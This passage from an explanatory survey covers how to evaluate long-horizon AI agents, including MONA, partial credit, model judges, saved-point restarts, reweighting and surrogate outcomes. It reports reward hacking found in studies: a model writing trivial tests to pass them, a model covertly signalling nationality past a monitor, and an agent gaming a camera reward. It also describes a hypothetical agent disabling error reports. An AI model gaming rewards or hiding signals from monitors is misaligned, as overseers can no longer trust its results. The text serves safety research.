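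### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

Better credit assignment can also teach an agent to exploit a faulty reward over many steps. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives up learning from later results to prevent this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. This is training with γ = 0, so any foresight it teaches has to come from the overseer. On Monday, an overseer might approve of copying the database before changing anything. Wednesday's invoices would have no effect on the reward for that action.

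The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the second reward easy to get. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on independent tests, because the reward for passing no longer influenced how it wrote the tests.

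In another test, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide from the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Unlike MONA, ordinary training taught the model to covertly signal the nationality through its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. The penalty may have mattered little, because the model still did this when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

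The tests with language models had only two steps. In a longer but much simpler grid world, the agent could push a box in front of a camera and then collect a reward twice. The agent became more likely to learn this trick as the researchers made training count rewards from further in the future.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent can still exploit the immediate reward, for example by writing code that contains the expected test answers. It also has an incentive to make an action look good to the overseer. It may pursue a harmful plan for other reasons, such as goals it learned before this training.

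The approval must not depend on an action's outcome. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of the loan summaries with the results of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. This requirement rules out checking each action against its outcome, the most obvious way to improve the forecasts.

An agent trained with MONA therefore also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who didn't know that duplicate customers could have two subscriptions would approve the deletion, and the agent wouldn't learn from the faulty invoices that followed, however many there were. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future agents whose plans people may be unable to evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems,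 for which they prefer better monitoring.

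## How can a choice be judged before its result is known?

MONA depends on an overseer who can judge an action before its effects appear. Anyone who compares two agents, or decides whether to let one keep working, needs the same skill, because waiting for the results takes time and money.

### The price of waiting for results

Suppose one agent completes the billing move 50% of the time and another 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists, a tester needs about 390 runs of each agent. If each run lasts a day, each agent must run for about 9,300 hours in total. Detecting a difference of five points instead of ten takes about four times as many runs.

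Running many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't lower the total cost. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, reports an average of $10.80 and 89 minutes per run. At that hourly rate, a one-day run would cost about $175, and comparing the two billing agents would cost about $136,000. Extra copies also can't shorten a fixed wait, such as the six months needed to see whether customers renew their subscriptions.

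Testers therefore often run each task only a few times. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a reliability study with 23,392 runs, has each model attempt each task three times, and lists the programming benchmark SWE-bench as using one attempt. Long tasks are also scarce, which is one reason METR can't measure the strongest models reliably. Fan and colleagues mention one long test, EdgeBench, in which an agent learns from one environment for 12 to 72 hours.

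By the time slow results arrive, users may have moved to another model. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. A six-month study of the oldest of these might finish when few people still used it.

A single result is also weak evidence of whether a choice was good. In the earlier example of the Monday evening check, checking was better when the chance of an error was one in five. But four times in five there is no error, and the agent that skips the check finishes an hour sooner. Anyone who judged by one run would usually prefer the worse choice. Detecting the difference in average hours lost would take about 200 runs with the check and 200 without, even if nothing else varied.

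Later actions can also hide the effect of earlier ones, for example when the agent undoes the deletion in time. Several methods are designed to avoid these problems.

| Method | Applied to Monday's deletion | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Count the requirements met by Monday night | Requirements that still matter on Wednesday |
| Judges | Have an expert or a model read the log | A judge who can foresee the effect |
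| Saved point | Restart just before the deletion and try something else | A situation that someone can restore |
| Simulation | Produce Wednesday's invoices from a copy | An accurate copy |
| Reweighted logs | Use past runs to estimate how a different policy would do | Logs that contain both choices |
| Surrogate outcome | Predict next year's corrections from the first week's complaints | Past cases with known results |

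### Partial credit

Partial credit scores an agent by the share of requirements it has met, rather than as a pass or fail. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to compare agents. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 runs per agent are enough to detect a ten-point difference in the average score.

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on 138 tasks by the share of requirements they meet. Human experts wrote the requirements for each task. An agent that meets six out of ten scores 60%, which is the pass mark. If it scores lower, a simulated user lists the unmet requirements and the agent can try again. The tasks belong to 32 scenarios, such as building a board game in five stages, and a scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5.2 had the highest average score,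 56.5%, and the weakest scored 27.0%.

An unweighted average counts every requirement equally. A billing move that meets nine of ten requirements scores 90%, even if the one it fails is that every customer receives a correct invoice.

*Agents' Last Exam*, a collection of professional tasks from 55 fields, deals with this by putting a gate before the score in many of its tasks. An agent that designs a path for a cutting machine, for example, gets zero if the tool would collide with something. Only if the path is free of collisions does the test measure its accuracy. With $g$ for the gate, which is 0 or 1, and $q$ for quality, the score is

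$$g \times q.$$

For the billing move, the gate could be that no customer is missing, and quality could be the share of invoices with the right layout.

One agent can have a higher pass rate than another but a lower average score. On the 67 easiest tasks, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness earned full marks on 38.1% and averaged 64.7%. In a simpler harness that Sun and colleagues built, the same model earned full marks on 32.8% but averaged 67.4%. A company that needs finished work would prefer the Codex harness, while one that can finish incomplete work itself might prefer the simpler one.

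Partial credit is most useful on tasks that almost every agent fails. In Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both passed none of the 38 hardest tasks, but GPT-5.5 averaged 11.2% in partial credit and GPT-5.4 averaged zero. If the tasks were a random sample, zero passes in 38 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. The researchers limited each run to five hours. Runs cost $3 to $10 each on average, and to save money the researchers repeated them for only some of the agents.

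A milestone measures how far an agent has got, but not whether its choices along the way were sensible. When the billing agent deletes the duplicates, the import runs, so a test that counts a working import as progress would give the agent credit for the deletion.

### What judges can see in a record

An expert can read the record of a run and rate its actions instead of counting milestones. This is expensive for long runs, so *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses language models to label every step of a computer-use task with the subgoal it serves and whether the agent makes progress on it. The researchers compare these labels with human ones. *LH-Bench* (2026) reports that guidance written by experts makes judgements of long work substantially more reliable.

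Model judges can agree closely with people about finished work. On 50 AgencyBench tasks, model judges and human experts agreed with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Rating a single action during a run is harder, because its value may depend on what happens later.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models that pick from a list of answers and give each a probability. In one run, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it put the mug in cold and then had to take it out and heat it. A model called JEV rated each action between 0 and 1 for whether it helped.

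| Action | Rating with the record up to the action | Rating with the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |

During a run, a judge has only the record so far, and on that basis JEV rated the shortcut as better. It made the same mistake when it chose actions itself. When an agent held an object it still had to clean, heat or cool, JEV gave a 64% probability to putting the object down and 15% to the steps that had to come first. Having the same model check its own choice in advance may therefore add little.

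The wording of the question also matters. When JEV was given a whole run and asked, after each action, whether the task would succeed, it rated actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether each action had helped, the gap was 0.36. The first gap was small because a whole run shows whether the task succeeded, so the correct answer is the same for every action.

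Liu and colleagues then used the ratings to train a small model on household tasks. The model succeeded on 82.9% of them when JEV was given the whole run and rated how much each action had helped, compared with 72.8% for GRPO in an earlier paper. When JEV was asked about success instead, the model succeeded on only 69.3%. When JEV was given only the record up to each action, both questions led to success rates of 78% to 79%, so ratings made without the rest of the run were still useful. No run was longer than 30 actions.

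A judge can also seem to detect faults that it can't see. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a model only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model could not have detected them, but it still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs that contained them.

Subtracting the rate at which the judge flags the clean runs that the faulty ones came from corrects for false alarms. For faults that did not break the outcome, the judge flagged 45% of the faulty runs and about 40% of the clean ones, a difference of only about five percentage points. For faults that did, it flagged 84% of the faulty runs and about 45% of the clean ones, a difference of about 39 points.

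### Forecasting how a run will end

A forecast can use many small signs in a record without rating each action. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, built such a forecaster, Precog-RM. It turns the actions and results of a run into numbers that represent their meaning, and a small network combines them into one point. From a few earlier runs of the same task, Precog-RM calculates an average point for successes and another for failures. If a new run lies at distance $d_s$ from the first and $d_f$ from the second, its forecast chance of success is

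$$\frac{e^{-d_s}}{e^{-d_s}+e^{-d_f}}.$$

At distances of 1 and 2, for example, the forecast is 73%.

Tests of Precog-RM covered customer service, software functions and medical diagnosis, using runs from three models. With about 33 earlier runs of each task, it gave a randomly chosen successful run a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one between 78% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only two successes and two failures per task, it matched the best simpler method with eight of each.

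These tests used complete runs, but a version of Precog-RM also makes forecasts during a run. Gill and colleagues used it to stop training runs early, which cut training computation by up to 47.3% while success stayed close to the usual level. Chen and colleagues cite related work in which the records of coding agents showed signs of strain before the agents failed.

The method needs finished runs of the same task, including both successes and failures, and a one-off billing move doesn't provide them. A warning can also come long after the choice that caused the trouble, as with the forecasts used in credit assignment.

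### Trying another action from a saved point

A tester can isolate one choice by returning to the moment before it and having the agent continue in different ways. Suppose the harness saves the database, the files and the agent's prompt at three on Monday afternoon, just before the agent deletes the duplicates. The tester starts 100 copies of the agent from this point and has fifty delete the duplicates immediately and fifty read ten pairs first. After that one action, every copy follows its usual policy until Wednesday at five.

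Suppose 20 of the copies that deleted and 35 of the copies that read end with correct invoices. Reading first then raises the estimated chance of success from 40% to 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 49 percentage points, so reading first is almost certainly better, but it is unclear by how much.

The two success rates are direct estimates of the value $Q^{\pi}(h,a)$. Nothing that happened before three o'clock can explain the difference, and good and bad luck afterwards tend to average out. Giving both groups the same new customers and emails would make the comparison more precise.

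The estimate applies only to an agent that behaves this way afterwards. If the agent always compared last month's invoices on Monday evening, most of the copies that made the deletion would find the problem in time, and the two rates would be much closer. To learn whether the deletion is bad for agents in general, a tester has to repeat the test with several policies.

Each copy runs for 50 hours, so the test takes 5,000 agent-hours. The tester can save most of that time by stopping each copy once a set of test invoices shows whether charges are missing.

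Liu and colleagues used 116 saved situations from 66 household tasks to compare instructions instead of single actions. In each situation, the agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. A hint to consider dependencies changed the six models' success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example raised one model's rate from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered another's from 89.7% to 85.3%. Every comparison started from the same situations with the same number of steps left, so differences in earlier work can't explain these results.

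### Simulated and reweighted runs

A simulation can show later effects that would take too long to observe in real life. The business simulations, for example, fit a year of trading into one run. A simulation can also include things that can't be returned to an earlier state in real life, such as customers who complain about their invoices, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated customers are.

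Testers can check parts of a simulation against human judgment. In AgencyBench, human experts explained why agents had missed requirements in 50 runs, and other experts rated how well the simulated user's feedback matched these explanations. The average rating was 4.69 out of 5. This is evidence that the simulated user gives realistic feedback on finished work, but not that a simulation can predict what users will do a month later.

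Reweighting needs no new runs. It estimates how a new policy would have done from the logs of an old one, by giving more weight to runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For a run of $H$ steps, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of each run's return multiplied by its weight. On average this is correct, provided the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

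When runs are long, a few very large weights dominate the average. Suppose that at every step the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After $H$ steps, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is $1.04^H$, so the variance grows exponentially with the length of the run. A thousand logged runs are then roughly as informative as 676 equally weighted runs at 10 steps, 20 at 100 steps and less than one at 200. A language model's action also consists of many tokens, each of which multiplies the weight by another factor.

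Reweighting is more practical when the policies differ at only one decision, because the factors for all the other decisions equal 1. If the old agent read the duplicates first in 100 of 500 runs, those 100 runs can show what would happen if it always did so. A plain average of their results could mislead, since the agent may have read the duplicates mainly when the data looked suspicious. Dividing each run's result by the recorded probability of reading in that run corrects for this. No correction is possible if the agent always deleted without reading first, or if nobody recorded the probabilities.

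### Surrogate outcomes

A **surrogate outcome** is an early measurement that predicts a later result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. With $S$ for the early measurements and $Y$ for the late result, the index is

$$\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid S = s\,].$$

A researcher learns this function from past cases in which both $S$ and $Y$ are known. A new experiment assigns people or jobs to two options at random, and only $S$ is available. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the two groups.

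Suppose a company's past software projects needed four extra hours of repairs over a year for every fault that users reported in the first month. If one agent's programs average five such faults and another's average eight, the index predicts that the first agent's programs will need an average of 12 fewer hours of repairs each over the year.

This prediction is reliable only under strong assumptions:

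- The choice of agent affects later repairs only through the early measurements.
- Nothing unmeasured, such as a demanding group of users, influences both early faults and later repairs.
- Early faults predict later repairs in the new programs as they did in the old ones.

If the first agent also writes tangled code that adds 20 hours of repairs without causing early faults, its programs need 8 more hours of repairs, not 12 fewer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls an early gain that comes with a later loss the surrogate paradox. It can occur if something unmeasured influences both early and late results, even when the early measurements capture the whole effect of the choice.

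Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard errors were 35% lower than with the actual long-term results, which would need about 2.4 times as many participants to give the same precision. But the standard errors don't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

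A later analysis of the same programme, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), found that the index came closer to the true effect when it included more quarters and more kinds of measurement, such as earnings and welfare payments. Assuming that the average effect of the first eight years would continue gave an estimate outside the confidence interval for the long-term effect.

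The index did worse on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports that the index substantially underestimated the fourth-year gains in earnings and employment. Participants earned less at first because they were training instead of working. The paper attributes the error to unmeasured differences in ability, which raises both early and late earnings. Similarly, an agent that rebuilds a faulty program instead of patching it could look worse than it is because it delivers less in the first week.

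### Early measurements on online platforms

Online platforms have long had to make decisions before they know the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical problem is to use one week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users in six months.

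The experts agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measure that matters later, was often hard to improve on.

Reversals were concentrated in certain kinds of change, including changes to the quality of content.

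| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook showed only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking | Activity was higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |

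These cases resemble the choice between a patch and a careful repair, because higher quality has an initial drawback but brings benefits later. If the same pattern holds for agents, early measurements would be least reliable for the choices where later effects matter most. The experiments tested changes to websites and apps, so applying their results to agents is an analogy.

The size of an effect can change over time even when its direction doesn't. When the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements, the effects after a year could be more than twice as large as those after two months. Estimates from ordinary user data, without an experiment, were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

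A surrogate can stop predicting the later result once people or agents try to improve it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises but may no longer predict activity on day 60. Similarly, an agent trained to reduce first-month fault reports could switch off the error messages that prompt users to report faults. If reports fell from five per program to one, the index would predict 16 fewer hours of repairs, even though the actual repair work might increase.

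For this reason, the experts recommend running at least a few long experiments to check each surrogate, and using it only for similar kinds of change. Such checks are difficult because platforms tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long ones are not a representative sample. Platforms also often update the feature during the experiment, in which case the result describes a series of versions. A company that replaces its agent's model twice during a six-month trial would have the same problem.

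### When training and evaluation share a mistake

Many of these early signals can also be used to reward individual steps during training. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues warn of correlated measurement bias, which arises if the people who build training rewards and those who build tests share a mistaken idea of progress.

Suppose the training reward and the test both count a working import as a milestone. After training, the billing agent deletes duplicates more readily and reaches 80% of milestones instead of 60%, but the share of its runs with correct invoices falls from 50% to 40%. The test score rises because the test has the same flaw as the reward. More test runs would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

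Chen and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They found no case of a test inheriting an error from a training signal, and they point out that independently built signals can confirm each other.

But training and testing share methods. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes 363 office tasks for training and 40 for testing, all graded by programs that check separate requirements. A good score on the test tasks would show that the agent had not just memorised the training tasks, but it would not reveal whether the requirements were poorly chosen. AgencyBench uses Claude Sonnet 4 both to simulate the user who gives feedback and to judge text and code. An agent that follows the feedback may therefore produce what that model rates highly without producing better work.

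*Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report on an agent model, describes Agents' Last Exam as complementing the model's training data with broad professional work. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private, which makes it harder to train on the answers. Keeping tasks private helps less if training and test tasks reward the same superficial features of a report or spreadsheet.

Checking final results helps only if the check is sound. Chen and colleagues cite a manual inspection of successful SWE-bench solutions, which found that the task description or comments had revealed the answer in 33% of them and that another 31% passed only because the tests were too weak. Removing these cases cut one leading system's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%.

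The experiments by Liu and colleagues were less exposed to this problem. JEV's ratings guided the training, but the household simulation determined whether the trained agent had completed each task. If JEV had rewarded useless actions, this should have shown up in the success rate, as it did when JEV had to predict whether the task would succeed.

Where no such check exists, using several judges that make different mistakes may help. Chen and colleagues cite a study of systems that monitor AI agents, in which three different monitors outperformed three copies of the same one by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of computing. The study did not examine how to measure progress on long tasks, and different models may still judge progress in the same way because they learned from similar data.
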